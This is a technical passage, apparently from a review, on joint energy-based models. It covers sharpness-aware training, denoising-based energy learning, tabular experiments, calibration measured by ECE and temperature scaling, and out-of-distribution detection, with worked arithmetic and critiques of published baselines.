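Yang, Su and Ji (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Performance Gaps of Joint Energy-Based Models*, made two further changes. The first is sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. Instead of the loss L(θ), SAM minimises

max L(θ + δ) over all changes δ of size at most ρ

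Suppose the loss is c·θ²/2, with its minimum at θ = 0, and ρ is 0.1. The worst loss within ρ of the minimum is 0.5 if c = 100 but 0.005 if c = 1. Ordinary training doesn't distinguish between the two minima because the loss is zero at both, while SAM favors the flatter one because its worst nearby loss is lower.

Flatness should also help prevent divergence. If small changes in the weights barely alter the energies, an old sample in the replay buffer is less likely to have an extreme energy when it is next drawn. The drawback is that SAM requires more computation, since it computes one gradient to find the worst nearby weights and another to update the weights.

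The second change is to data augmentation, the random cropping and flipping of training images. SADA-JEM uses augmented images for the cross-entropy term and unaltered images for the energy term. Augmentation helps a classifier because shifting an image doesn't change its class, but an energy model trained on augmented images learns the density of cropped images with padded borders rather than that of the original images.

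SADA-JEM improved on JEM++ by 1.4 points in accuracy and lowered the FID from 38.0 to 9.41. Some of the accuracy gain may come from SAM, which was designed for ordinary classifiers and improves them too. Measuring the energy term's effect on accuracy would require comparing SADA-JEM with the same network trained with SAM and cross-entropy alone.

### Different figures for the same models

Later papers sometimes report different figures. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared several hybrid models on CIFAR-10 with its own, which adds adversarial training to a JEM.

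| Model | Accuracy and FID in its own paper | Accuracy and FID in Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Original JEM | 92.9%, 38.4 | 92.90%, 38.40 |
| JEM++ | 94.1%, 38.0 | 93.73%, 37.12 |
| SADA-JEM | 95.5%, 9.41 | 96.03%, 17.38 |

The figures for the original JEM, including its Inception Score of 8.76, match the 2019 paper exactly, so they probably come from that paper and not from a new run. When Knopov retrained the original model, its accuracy was almost the same but its best FID was 44.5.

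SADA-JEM's FID is almost twice as high as in its own paper, yet its accuracy is half a point better. Computing FID differently could not change the accuracy, so the two pairs of figures must come from different trained models. Using fewer SGLD steps per update could produce this combination, because it saves time but makes the samples worse. Both FIDs are less than half the original JEM's 38.4, so SADA-JEM's samples are clearly better, though the size of the improvement is uncertain.

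The starting points used to generate images can matter even more than this. Jiang and colleagues list two FIDs for WEAT, an adversarially trained classifier that can also generate images. Its FID is 30.74 when its chains start from images built with principal component analysis, which summarises how the training images vary, but 177.92 with the kind of starting points that JEM++ introduced. A small difference in FID between two papers therefore means little unless the images were generated in the same way.

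The same paper gives a rough idea of how much longer smoother training takes. On one RTX 3090 graphics card, 100 epochs of the combined method took 31.66 hours when built on JEM++ and 66.64 hours when built on SADA-JEM. Both times include adversarial training, so they don't show how long JEM++ or SADA-JEM takes alone, but a factor of about two is what one would expect from SAM's extra gradient computation.

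None of these changes removes the risk of collapse. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* that JEM++ and SADA-JEM inherit SGLD's instability because they still depend on it. Jiang and colleagues describe collapse as a known problem when training energy-based models on complex data. How often each recipe fails is uncertain because Knopov's four runs tested only the original recipe and a version with a modified sampler.

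### EGC: learning the energy by removing noise

Guo, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *EGC*, dropped sampling from training altogether. They borrowed the approach of diffusion models, which learn to generate images by learning to remove noise from them. Leaving out some scaling factors, training adds noise to a real image,

x_noisy = x + σ·ε, with ε drawn from a standard normal distribution,

and then uses the slope of the marginal energy to predict that noise. The loss is the squared error of the prediction:

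‖σ · ∇E(x_noisy) − ε‖²

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. The best possible prediction is the average noise over all the ways x_noisy could have arisen. By a standard result, this average equals −σ times the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. At the minimum of the loss, ∇E therefore equals the gradient of the true energy of noisy images. As in SGLD, the normalizing constant drops out.

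This method can fit the bell curve without sampling from the model. The slope of the energy at x_noisy is a·x_noisy, so if the data have an average x² of 4 and σ is 1, the average loss is 5a² − 2a + 1. The loss is lowest at a = 0.2, where the model's average x² is 5, matching the noisy data (4 from the data plus 1 from the noise). As the noise shrinks, a approaches 0.25, the value for the clean data.

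In EGC, a forward pass through the network gives the logits, which classify the noisy image and define its energy. A backward pass gives the energy's gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows how to remove some of the noise. Training repeats this at many noise levels, with a cross-entropy term for the labels. To generate an image, EGC starts from pure noise and removes it in stages.

Learning from a slope requires a second backward pass, so each update takes more compute than in ordinary classifier training, but it doesn't need a 20-step sampling chain first. The loss is a squared error, so it cannot fall below zero, unlike the energy difference in a JEM's loss.

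### Why image size was a barrier

EGC reached 78.9% accuracy and an FID of 6.05 on ImageNet. Yin and colleagues say that SGLD-based JEMs are limited to images of 32 × 32 pixels because SGLD is unstable.

Computing time is also a barrier. A 256 × 256 colour image has 196,608 values, 64 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and the computation per SGLD step grows by about the same factor. The original JEM's 36 hours on one GPU would therefore become 96 days. ImageNet also has about 26 times as many training images, which brings the total to nearly seven years. This assumes that 20 steps are still enough, although a larger image may well need more. EGC also has to process large images, but it doesn't multiply the computation by the length of a chain.

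Training is no longer strictly limited to 32 × 32 pixels. Jiang and colleagues used SGLD to train their combined model on 100 ImageNet classes at 64 × 64 pixels. In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) trained JEMs at 128 × 128 pixels, though the images were computer renderings of bumpy surfaces in only two classes.

Chang Ortega and colleagues also trained on ImageNet, after compressing each image with a pretrained autoencoder, a network that turns images into shorter codes and back. It turns a 256 × 256 image into 4,096 numbers, not many more than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. SGLD then runs on these codes instead of the full-size images. They show generated images only as illustrations and report no FID to compare with EGC's 6.05.

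Even with compression, the researchers allotted each ImageNet model four to five days of training on an NVIDIA B200, a recent data-centre GPU. To keep training stable, they used small learning rates, added a little noise to the inputs, and shrank the SGLD steps to zero along each chain. They left out batch normalization because it often prevented the energy model from converging, so restoring it, as JEM++ did, does not work in every setting.

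### JEMs on tables

The compute needed for sampling is easier to study on tabular data, where training takes seconds or minutes. In *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues (2026) compared JEMs with other methods on 29 datasets. Five were large, with roughly 8,000 to 65,000 training rows, and 24 were small, with at most 2,000 rows in total. They ran every method with five random seeds.

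Three energy-based models and an ordinary classifier used nearly the same small network and the same number of weight updates:

- JEM-SGLD follows the original recipe, but with noise that matches the step size, so its sampler targets the model's own density.
- JEM-ED replaces the sampling with energy discrepancy. Training slightly alters each real row to get a few neighbours, then lowers the energy of the real row relative to theirs.
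- TabED-joint also uses energy discrepancy, but treats the label as one more column and has no cross-entropy term.

The table below also includes XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. Realism measures how hard it is for an XGBoost classifier to tell generated rows from real ones, and real data score close to 1.

| Model | Large tables: accuracy | ECE | Realism | Small tables: accuracy | ECE | Realism |
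|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 85.3% | 0.019 | – | 82.2% | 0.146 | – |
| JEM-SGLD | 82.7% | 0.042 | 0.104 | 83.2% | 0.077 | 0.483 |
| JEM-ED | 85.4% | 0.015 | 0.160 | 82.9% | 0.121 | 0.587 |
| TabED-joint | 83.3% | 0.024 | 0.156 | 82.0% | 0.068 | 0.573 |
| XGBoost | 85.4% | 0.010 | – | 84.0% | 0.056 | – |

On the small tables, JEM-SGLD has about half the calibration error of the ordinary classifier. d'Hondt and colleagues suggest that learning the density regularises the model when data are scarce. They add that they did little to prevent overfitting, which may have influenced the results.

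Another possible explanation is the learning rate, which was 0.001 for the ordinary classifier, 0.0005 for JEM-ED and 0.0001 for JEM-SGLD. All three trained for 2,000 updates of 256 rows, which is at least 400 passes over a small table. A higher learning rate makes it easier for a network to memorise such a table and become overconfident, and the three models' calibration errors rise with their learning rates. On the large tables, where memorising is harder, a low learning rate could instead leave a model undertrained. That would fit the results there, where JEM-SGLD is less accurate and worse calibrated than the ordinary classifier. Running the ordinary classifier at all three learning rates would test this explanation.

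TabED-joint helps explain why accuracy fell to 30.1% when Grathwohl and colleagues removed the cross-entropy term and introduced separate normalizing constants in the same ablation. TabED-joint also lacks a cross-entropy term but keeps a single constant, and its accuracy is only 2.1 points below JEM-ED's on the large tables and 0.9 points below on the small ones. This suggests that the separate constants caused much of the drop, although tables are far simpler than photographs and the two experiments used different training methods.

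Energy discrepancy takes much less computation than SGLD. On the large tables, JEM-ED with four altered neighbours per row needed 108 times fewer arithmetic operations than JEM-SGLD with 20 steps. The difference in time was much smaller, with JEM-ED taking 25 seconds and JEM-SGLD 47, and with 32 neighbours JEM-ED took 170 seconds. d'Hondt and colleagues suspect that the way they implemented changes to categorical columns slowed JEM-ED down, because on purely numerical tables the time hardly depended on the number of neighbours.

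The number of SGLD steps affected the generated rows much more than the classifier. On the large tables, reducing the steps from 20 to 2 lowered accuracy only from 82.9% to 82.6%, but realism fell from 0.106 to 0.037. A similar trade-off would fit the two sets of figures for SADA-JEM.

The energy-based models were not competitive for practical use. TabICL, a network pretrained on many artificial tables, was more accurate and scored 0.652 for realism on the large tables and 0.883 on the small ones. d'Hondt and colleagues also found that a separate classifier and generator were usually at least as good as the best joint model for the same amount of computation. They did not test OOD detection or adversarial robustness, where benefits might justify a JEM despite its weak samples.

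### Varying the weight of the density

Chang Ortega and colleagues varied the balance between classification and density to find out which version of the network behaves most like human vision. Their training maximises

α · c · log p(x) + (1 − α) · log p(y|x)

At α = 0 the network is an ordinary classifier, and at α = 1 it learns only the density, without labels. The factor c rescales the density term so that both terms have gradients of the same size before weighting. Without it, one gradient could be orders of magnitude larger than the other, and α would not reflect the actual balance between them. Because of c, α = 0.5 is not the same as the original JEM's equal weighting.

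They trained models at 11 values of α, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and compared them with people on six benchmarks.

| What the benchmark compares | Best α |
|---|---|
| Which parts of an image people and the network use to recognise an object | 0.3 |
| How glossy a rendered surface looks | 0.5 |
| Which of two distorted image patches looks more like the original | 0.6 |
| Whether people and the network misclassify the same distorted images | about 0.5–0.6 |
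| Whether shape or texture decides the class when they conflict | about 0.5–0.6 |
| How people's labels for ambiguous CIFAR-10 images are spread over the classes | 0.8 |

An intermediate value did best on all six, much as in Lasserre, Bishop and Minka's hybrids. The design is also well suited to showing that the density term changes what a network learns, because the network and data stay the same within each benchmark.

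The purely generative model (α = 1) is trained without labels, so nothing ties its class probabilities to the correct classes. It is bound to do badly on benchmarks that depend on its classifications, which makes comparisons with it on them less informative. These include the benchmarks on ambiguous images, misclassified images, and shape versus texture. The similarity and gloss benchmarks allow a fairer comparison because they use the network's internal features. On gloss, the pure classifier agreed with people better than the purely generative model did, and the mixture at α = 0.5 agreed better than either.

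The benefit on ambiguous images could also come from less confident predictions. People often disagree about these images, so a classifier that is almost certain of one class scores badly even when that class is the most popular answer. The standard classifiers used for comparison were trained without label smoothing, a common way to reduce overconfidence. Comparing against a classifier with softened probabilities would show how much of the gain requires learning the density.

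The results on shape and texture are more direct evidence that the density has an effect. Each test image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People choose the shape about 96% of the time, and the best mixed models did so nearly 70% of the time. This preference increased steadily with α. Chang Ortega and colleagues then ran SGLD on the test images before classifying them, without retraining the network. This strengthened the preference for shape in the models with α of at least 0.3 and had almost no effect on the ordinary classifier.

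## Calibration on images and text

Calibration is how closely a classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top class, matches its accuracy. Both depend only on p(y|x), so training a JEM on p(x) can improve calibration only through the shared weights. Published comparisons mostly show an improvement, but its size depends heavily on the baseline classifier.

### Expected calibration error

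The ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over bins of confidence. Grathwohl and colleagues use 20 bins, each 0.05 wide. With n predictions in total and n_b of them in bin b,

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Suppose a classifier makes 60 predictions with confidence 0.95 and gets 80% of them right, and makes 40 with confidence 0.60 and gets 55% of them right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11, or 11%.

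This classifier is overconfident in both bins, so its ECE is its average confidence (0.81) minus its overall accuracy (0.70). Average confidence cannot exceed 1, so if a classifier is overconfident in every bin, its ECE cannot exceed its error rate, which is 0.30 here. On CIFAR-10, where error rates are only a few percent, such a classifier's ECE can be at most a few percent.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a bin. A classifier might give 100 photographs a confidence of 0.9 and get all 50 daylight pictures right but only 40 of the 50 night pictures. Its ECE would be zero, although it is underconfident on the daylight pictures and overconfident on the night ones. *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) describes such a case on CIFAR-10H, which adds people's labels and reaction times to CIFAR-10 images. The correction with the lowest ECE (0.80%)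 had a calibration error of 1.12% across reaction times, while another correction with a higher ECE (1.18%) had an error of only 0.86%.

A classifier can also have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A classifier with 70% accuracy that reported 70% confidence every time would have an ECE of zero. *Re-Examining Calibration* (2022) reports a similar case, a question-answering model that got 32.9% of the questions right. Rescaling its confidence cut the ECE from 27.1% to 4.0%, but MacroCE, which is lower when right answers get high confidence and wrong answers get low confidence, fell only from 43.6% to 42.5%.

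Small test sets inflate the ECE. If a perfectly calibrated classifier makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.9, its accuracy will typically differ from 90% by two or three points by chance, and the ECE counts this difference as miscalibration. Spreading the same predictions over four bins would roughly double this error.

### Results on images

Grathwohl and colleagues focused on CIFAR-100, where classifiers make enough mistakes for calibration to matter. The ordinary classifier, at 74.2% accuracy, was highly overconfident, while the JEM, at 72.2%, was, in their words, "nearly perfectly calibrated". *Generative Max-Mahalanobis Classifiers for Image Classification, Generation and More* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2021) lists an ECE of 22.32% for an ordinary classifier and 4.87% for the JEM. It gives the ordinary classifier's accuracy as 72.6% instead of 74.2%, so this may not be the same network.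 If the classifier with 72.6% accuracy was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was about 95%.

Training as a JEM reduced calibration error by 17 points to 4.87%, which is a large improvement but still far from perfect. There was much less room for improvement on the other two datasets. The CIFAR-10 figures are below. GMMC is an energy-based classifier developed by Yang, Ye and colleagues.

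| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE as a share of the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 93.6% | 5.5% | 86% |
| Original JEM | 92.9% | 4.2% | 59% |
| JEM++, 10 steps | 93.5% | 2.35% | 36% |
| SADA-JEM, 10 steps | 96.0% | 2.04% | 51% |
| GMMC | 94.1% | 1.33% | 23% |

The original JEM improved on the ordinary classifier by only 1.3 points. Grathwohl and colleagues call both classifiers well calibrated because their accuracy is so high. On SVHN, the JEM was slightly worse, at 2.08% against the ordinary classifier's 1.91%.

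Later training methods improved on the original JEM's calibration. Yang and Ji report that JEM++ lowered the ECE on CIFAR-100 from 4.87% to 3.3%. Yang, Su and Ji found that more SGLD steps made SADA-JEM's calibration slightly worse but raised its accuracy. The main experiments with VERA cover accuracy, generated images and OOD detection, but not calibration. VERA would be useful for testing whether learning the density improves calibration, because Grathwohl, Kelly and colleagues trained it with two balances between classification and density. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 76.1% with equal weights, and reached 93.2% only when the cross-entropy term counted 100 times as much. If learning the density does improve calibration, the second version should benefit less.

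The experiment with only 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images is more informative about the cause. The extra unlabelled images did not make the JEM more accurate, but Grathwohl and colleagues report a noticeable improvement in calibration. This is hard to explain unless the p(x) term, the only one that uses those images, influences confidence. However, it is unclear from their description whether calibration improved compared with the ordinary classifier or with a JEM trained on the 4,000 images alone. Only the second comparison would isolate the effect of the unlabelled images.

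### How overconfident the baseline was

A WideResNet with batch normalization, a typical CIFAR-10 classifier of the time, is wrong on 4.2% of the test images, so overconfidence alone cannot push its ECE above 4.2%. The table therefore pairs the 5.5% ECE with the network without batch normalization, which is wrong on 6.4%. This baseline was almost as overconfident as it could be, with an average confidence of about 99% and an ECE at 86% of the 6.4% maximum.

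The original JEM's ECE on CIFAR-10 was also 4.2%, so it was no better calibrated than the standard WideResNet would be in the worst case, where that network assigns 100% confidence to every prediction.

The same arithmetic applies to SADA-JEM. Yang, Su and Ji compare its ECE of 2.04% with the same 5.5%, but elsewhere they list an ordinary classifier with 96.2% accuracy and one trained with SAM that reaches 97.2%. If these two are overconfident, their ECEs are at most their error rates, 3.8% and 2.8%. SADA-JEM's ECE would then be at most 0.8 points lower than that of the SAM-trained classifier, and it may not be lower at all, since the paper doesn't report that classifier's ECE.

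CIFAR-100 leaves more room for a real gain in calibration. Yang and Ji list an ordinary classifier with batch normalization at 78.9% accuracy on this dataset, so its ECE could be as high as about 21%, far above the JEM's 4.87%. Its actual ECE depends on details of training. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a network's size, normalization and regularization all strongly affect its calibration. Grathwohl and colleagues had removed the normalization, and their published settings don't include weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, so their baseline may have had too little regularization. For comparison, the uncorrected classifier in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers* had an ECE of 1.90% on CIFAR-10H, lower than that of the original JEM on CIFAR-10.

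### Temperature scaling

There is a much cheaper remedy for overconfidence. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T before the softmax:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)[y] / T) / Σ_y′ exp(f(x)[y′] / T)

Temperature scaling divides a trained classifier's logits by a constant T, chosen to minimise the cross-entropy loss on labelled examples held out from training. For an input with logits 5, 1 and 0, the top class has a probability of 0.976. With T = 2 the logits become 2.5, 0.5 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.821. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does not change. A JEM can use temperature scaling too, but it should keep the original logits for its density, since dividing them would also change the energies.

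Guo, Pleiss and colleagues concluded that temperature scaling was the simplest and fastest of the corrections they tried, and often the most effective. In the question-answering test described earlier, it cut the ECE from 27.1% to 4.0%. That reduction is larger than the JEM's on CIFAR-100 and required only one extra parameter, whereas the JEM needed about 20 times the usual computation and lost two points of accuracy.

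The papers on image JEMs compare them with uncorrected classifiers, so they don't show whether a JEM is better calibrated than an ordinary network after temperature scaling. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) gives a reason to make this comparison. Networks differ in their overall confidence, which can hide other differences in calibration, and temperature scaling removes this effect. If a JEM still had lower calibration error with the best temperature for each network, it would have learned something about which inputs are hard. If the errors were equal, the JEM's original advantage would be due only to lower overall confidence.

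Grathwohl and colleagues point out that a JEM needs no additional data for calibration, whereas corrections applied after training need held-out labels. This advantage is small on CIFAR-100, because one can set aside a few thousand of the 50,000 training images, but it would matter more with only a few hundred labels in total.

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input, but *Parameterized Temperature Scaling for Boosting the Expressive Power in Post-Hoc Uncertainty Calibration* (2021) reports lower calibration errors when T varies from prediction to prediction. Temperature scaling also works less well on unfamiliar data. In *Re-Examining Calibration*, the ECE was higher on questions from other datasets than on familiar ones, even after the correction. A model that estimates how typical an input is might reduce both problems.

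The benefit of temperature scaling also varies in more recent work. *h-calibration* (2025) compares about twenty corrections. On one of its measures of calibration error, temperature scaling reduced the error of three CIFAR-10 networks by 25%, 35% and 47%. The paper's own method did much better on average across all the datasets, though not on every network. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) covers text on which human annotators disagree. There, temperature scaling slightly raised the ECE of one baseline, from 0.061 to 0.068. The networks in both papers are far smaller than the largest in use today, so these figures are weak evidence of how well current large classifiers are calibrated.

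The 2026 paper also found that improving one kind of calibration can worsen another. Temperature scaling cut the ECE of the paper's own method from 0.193 to 0.079, but increased the distance between its probabilities and the distribution of annotators' labels from 0.490 to 0.528. Chang Ortega and colleagues measured this second kind of calibration, comparing JEMs with people's labels for ambiguous images, so their result does not imply a low ECE.

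### Joint energy training on text

The most complete comparison with other calibration methods was done on text. In *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models*, He, McCann and colleagues (2021) added an energy term while fine-tuning RoBERTa, a network pretrained on large amounts of text. They used eight tasks from GLUE, a standard collection that includes judging the sentiment of film reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

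SGLD does not work on text because words, unlike pixel values, cannot change in small steps. He and colleagues therefore used noise-contrastive estimation, which trains the energy by having the network distinguish real sentences from artificial ones. They made the artificial sentences with GPT-2, a language model, which they fine-tuned to rewrite training sentences from copies with 40% of the words hidden. For instance, it turned "absolutely and completely ridiculous" into "absolutely and completely hilarious". Sentences from an earlier version that wrote freely were too easy to distinguish from real text, so the network learned little from them.

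In most experiments there were K = 8 artificial sentences for each real one. With Ê(x) for the energy the network computes, it estimates the probability that a sentence is real as

1 / (1 + K · exp(Ê(x)))

At Ê = 0 this is 1/9, the share of real sentences, and at Ê = −4 it is 0.87. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy for this two-way decision, and it is added to the cross-entropy for the task. Computing it requires neither a sampling chain nor the normalizing constant Z.

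The resulting density is GPT-2's probability of the sentence multiplied by exp(−Ê), up to a constant. Ê only has to capture how real sentences differ from sentences GPT-2 generates, so a low Ê means that a sentence looks real rather than generated, not necessarily that it is common.

He and colleagues tried three definitions of Ê:

- **Scalar:** a separate output layer on top of RoBERTa computes the energy, and the logits play no part in it.
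- **Hidden:** the energy is the marginal energy, as in a JEM.
- **Sharp-hidden:** the energy is minus the largest logit. For logits of 5, 1 and 0 this gives −5, against −5.02 for the hidden version.

They compared these with three calibration methods. PosCal adds a penalty for miscalibration during training. Temperature scaling and the scaling-binning calibrator correct the probabilities after training. GLUE's test labels are not public, so the researchers split each development set in two, using one half for testing and the other for fitting the corrections. They also fitted both corrections on the training set to see how well the corrections work without held-out labels.

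The table gives averages over nine test sets from eight tasks. Performance means accuracy, except on one task, which uses a correlation coefficient. The ECE here covers the probabilities of all classes, not just the top one, so it is not comparable with the image figures.

| Method | Needs held-out labels | Performance | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | No | 0.802 | 0.102 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on training data | No | 0.802 | 0.096 |
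| Scaling-binning, fitted on training data | No | 0.791 | 0.096 |
| PosCal | No | 0.810 | 0.092 |
| Energy, scalar | No | 0.801 | 0.073 |
| Energy, hidden | No | 0.807 | 0.063 |
| Energy, sharp-hidden | No | 0.815 | 0.069 |
| Temperature scaling, fitted on held-out data | Yes | 0.802 | 0.072 |
| Scaling-binning, fitted on held-out data | Yes | 0.802 | 0.052 |

When no held-out labels were available, all three energy versions were clearly better calibrated than every alternative, with little loss in performance. The two corrections help little when fitted on the training set, presumably because a network's confidence is more justified on examples it has already learned.

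The energy versions lose their lead when compared with methods that recalibrate using held-out labels. Scaling-binning has the lowest average ECE and beats the hidden version on seven of the nine test sets. Temperature scaling has a higher average ECE than the hidden version, but only because of one task, RTE, where it scores 0.235 against 0.148. Over the other eight test sets, temperature scaling averages 0.052 and the hidden version 0.053.

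Results on the smaller tasks are less reliable because there are so few test examples. The test half of RTE contains only about 140, and that of WNLI about 35. On 35 examples, a perfectly calibrated classifier with 57% accuracy could easily show an ECE of 0.07 by chance. Ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.058 on WNLI and the energy versions between 0.033 and 0.073, so the differences there are not meaningful. The gains on the larger tasks are more reliable. On MNLI, for example, the energy versions reduced the ECE from 0.067 to between 0.027 and 0.038, though on QQP it hardly changed.

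### Whether the density causes the gain

He and colleagues suggest that a network that models p(x) can make less confident predictions on unusual inputs. On film reviews, the hidden and sharp-hidden versions were less confident about sentences with higher energy. For one low-energy review, the probability of the top class went from 0.999 under ordinary fine-tuning to 0.998 with the energy term. For a high-energy review, it fell from 0.994 to 0.655. Temperature scaling could not produce both changes with a single temperature, since the first needs T of about 1.1 and the second T of about 8. These are two selected examples, though, and the pattern was absent on QNLI, where the energy versions still cut the ECE from 0.043 to 0.016.

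The scalar version is a better test, because its energy does not use the logits. It still lowered the average ECE from 0.102 to 0.073, about three quarters of the hidden version's reduction. Training the shared network on a second task is therefore enough to get most of the benefit on text, without reading the classifier's logits as a density, which is the defining idea of a JEM. Extra computation does not explain the improvement, because fine-tuning the ordinary classifier for longer made its ECE worse. A second task unrelated to density, such as filling in missing words, might help as much, but this has not been tested.

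On images, the energy term could plausibly restrain confidence even if the model doesn't learn a good density. In ordinary training, the loss on a correctly classified image keeps falling as its logits are scaled up. If an image with logits 5, 1 and 0 belongs to the first class, doubling the logits cuts its loss from 0.025 to 0.0004. In a JEM, larger logits also tend to magnify the energy differences between real images and samples. In Knopov's runs, the samples had slightly lower energy than the real images during stable training, so magnifying the difference would have raised the energy part of the loss. The energy term would then act as a general penalty on large logits. This could also explain why calibration improves most on CIFAR-100, where the baseline was most overconfident, and not at all on SVHN.

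GMMC's low ECE on CIFAR-10 may come partly from rescaling its logits, which makes it weaker evidence that modelling the density improves calibration. GMMC places each class at a fixed point in the network's feature space, and the logit of a class is minus the squared distance from the image's features to that point, divided by 2γ². Yang and colleagues estimate γ² from the training data after training. Because γ² divides all the logits equally, it acts as a temperature. On CIFAR-100, GMMC had an ECE of 7.80%, worse than the original JEM's 4.87%.

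Theory also suggests that calibration does not require modelling a density. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) analyses a simplified classifier with an ordinary regularization penalty. Choosing the penalty strength that minimized error and then applying temperature scaling gave the best accuracy and a calibration error of around 0.1% at the confidence level examined. The equivalent experiment on CIFAR-100 would compare a JEM with an ordinary WideResNet trained with batch normalization and weight decay, fitting a temperature for each model.

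## Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input and flags those that score too low. Learning the density should help most here, because an OOD score can use p(x) directly, whereas calibration depends only on p(y|x). On photographs, however, the original JEM's density was a worse score than its own class probabilities. Later work found that the same energy formula does better on an ordinary classifier.

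### How density failed in other models

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) explain in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that density seems a natural test because a classifier has probably seen too few examples in low-density regions to be reliable there. One could therefore fit a density model to the training inputs and refuse to classify any input whose density falls below a threshold.

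"Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?" tested whether density can identify unfamiliar images, using Glow, a model that computes its density exactly and has no unknown normalizing constant. After training on CIFAR-10, Glow needed an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value to encode a CIFAR-10 test image but only 2.39 for an SVHN house number. Fewer bits mean higher density. Over an image's 3,072 values, the difference is about 3,300 bits, so a typical house number has about 2^3300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. Two other kinds of generative model also gave SVHN the higher density, as did an average of five Glow models. In Grathwohl and colleagues' tests, Glow had an AUROC of 0.05 on these two datasets, which means that a random CIFAR-10 photograph had higher density than a random house number only about one time in twenty.

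SVHN images get higher densities than CIFAR-10 images because they have roughly the same average pixel values but vary less around those averages. Under a bell curve with variance s², data with the same centre and variance v have an average log-density of −v/(2s²) plus a constant, so less varied data have a higher average. Nalisnick and colleagues derived a similar approximate result for a simplified Glow, and it holds whatever the model's weights are. They could raise the density of CIFAR-10 images by making them greyer, and images of a single uniform colour had the highest density.

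A related problem is that a point can have high density and still be an unlikely sample. A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, with variance 1 in each, has its highest density at the centre, but almost all its samples lie about √3072 ≈ 55 away because there is so much more space at that distance. The region where samples tend to fall is called the typical set.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) tests whether the average log-density of a group of inputs is unusually high or low. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images and every group of ten, but only about 1% of CIFAR-10 groups. It is less useful for a single image because it relies on having several inputs known to come from the same source.

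### Three scores for a JEM

Grathwohl and colleagues compared three scores, each of which should be higher for familiar inputs:

- The log-density, log p(x), which ranks inputs by their marginal energy, lowest first.
- The confidence, max_y p(y|x), which is available for any classifier.
- The negative gradient norm, −‖∇_x log p(x)‖, which is higher if the density changes little when the pixels change.

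The third score is their attempt to account for the typical set. They argue that if a point has high density but the region around it has little probability, the density must change rapidly nearby, so the gradient should be large.

The gradient-norm score fails for a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a 32×32 colour image. The log-density is −‖x‖²/2 plus a constant, so the gradient norm at x is ‖x‖, which is about 55 at a typical sample and zero at the centre. The score would therefore rank the centre as the most familiar point, even though it lies far outside the typical set.

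The gradient score may still work on a JEM for a different reason. Each step of the JEM's sampler moves an image by this gradient plus a little noise, so the gradient norm is the distance the image would move in one step without the noise. Nijkamp and colleagues found that when chains are short, training shapes the slope of the energy so that the chains reach realistic images in the steps available. Unrealistic images should then have larger gradient norms, whether or not the density is accurate.

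### Results on CIFAR-10

All the models below were trained on CIFAR-10, and the values are AUROCs. The blended images are interpolations between CIFAR-10 images, and CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces.

| Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CelebA | Blended CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | Plain grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, density | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Du and Mordatch's EBM, density | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
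| JEM, density | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| JEM, confidence | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.84 |
| JEM, gradient | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Ordinary classifier, confidence | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

The JEM's density avoids Glow's failure on SVHN. Its AUROC of 0.67 means that the ranking is wrong in a third of the comparisons, although Grathwohl and colleagues conclude that it consistently gives familiar data the higher likelihood. For plain grey images, the AUROC is only 0.51. Every image in that test is the same, so a blank grey square has a higher density than about half of the CIFAR-10 test images. Grathwohl and colleagues nevertheless describe the JEM as the only generative model whose likelihood is usable on this test.

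The ordinary classifier's confidence beats the JEM's density on every test except CelebA and uniform noise. It is fairer to compare the two classifiers' confidence. On that measure, the JEM averages 0.83 over the first four columns and the ordinary classifier averages 0.79. But the JEM scores 0.79 on CelebA and the ordinary classifier only 0.62, and without CelebA the ordinary classifier is slightly ahead, at 0.85 against 0.84.

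As a detector of uniform noise, the JEM's confidence scores 0.41, which is worse than chance, while its density separates noise from photographs perfectly. This is possible because the energy term can push all of a noise image's logits down together, which lowers the image's density but can leave the network highly confident in one class. So it helps to check the density as well when using a JEM's confidence as a detector.

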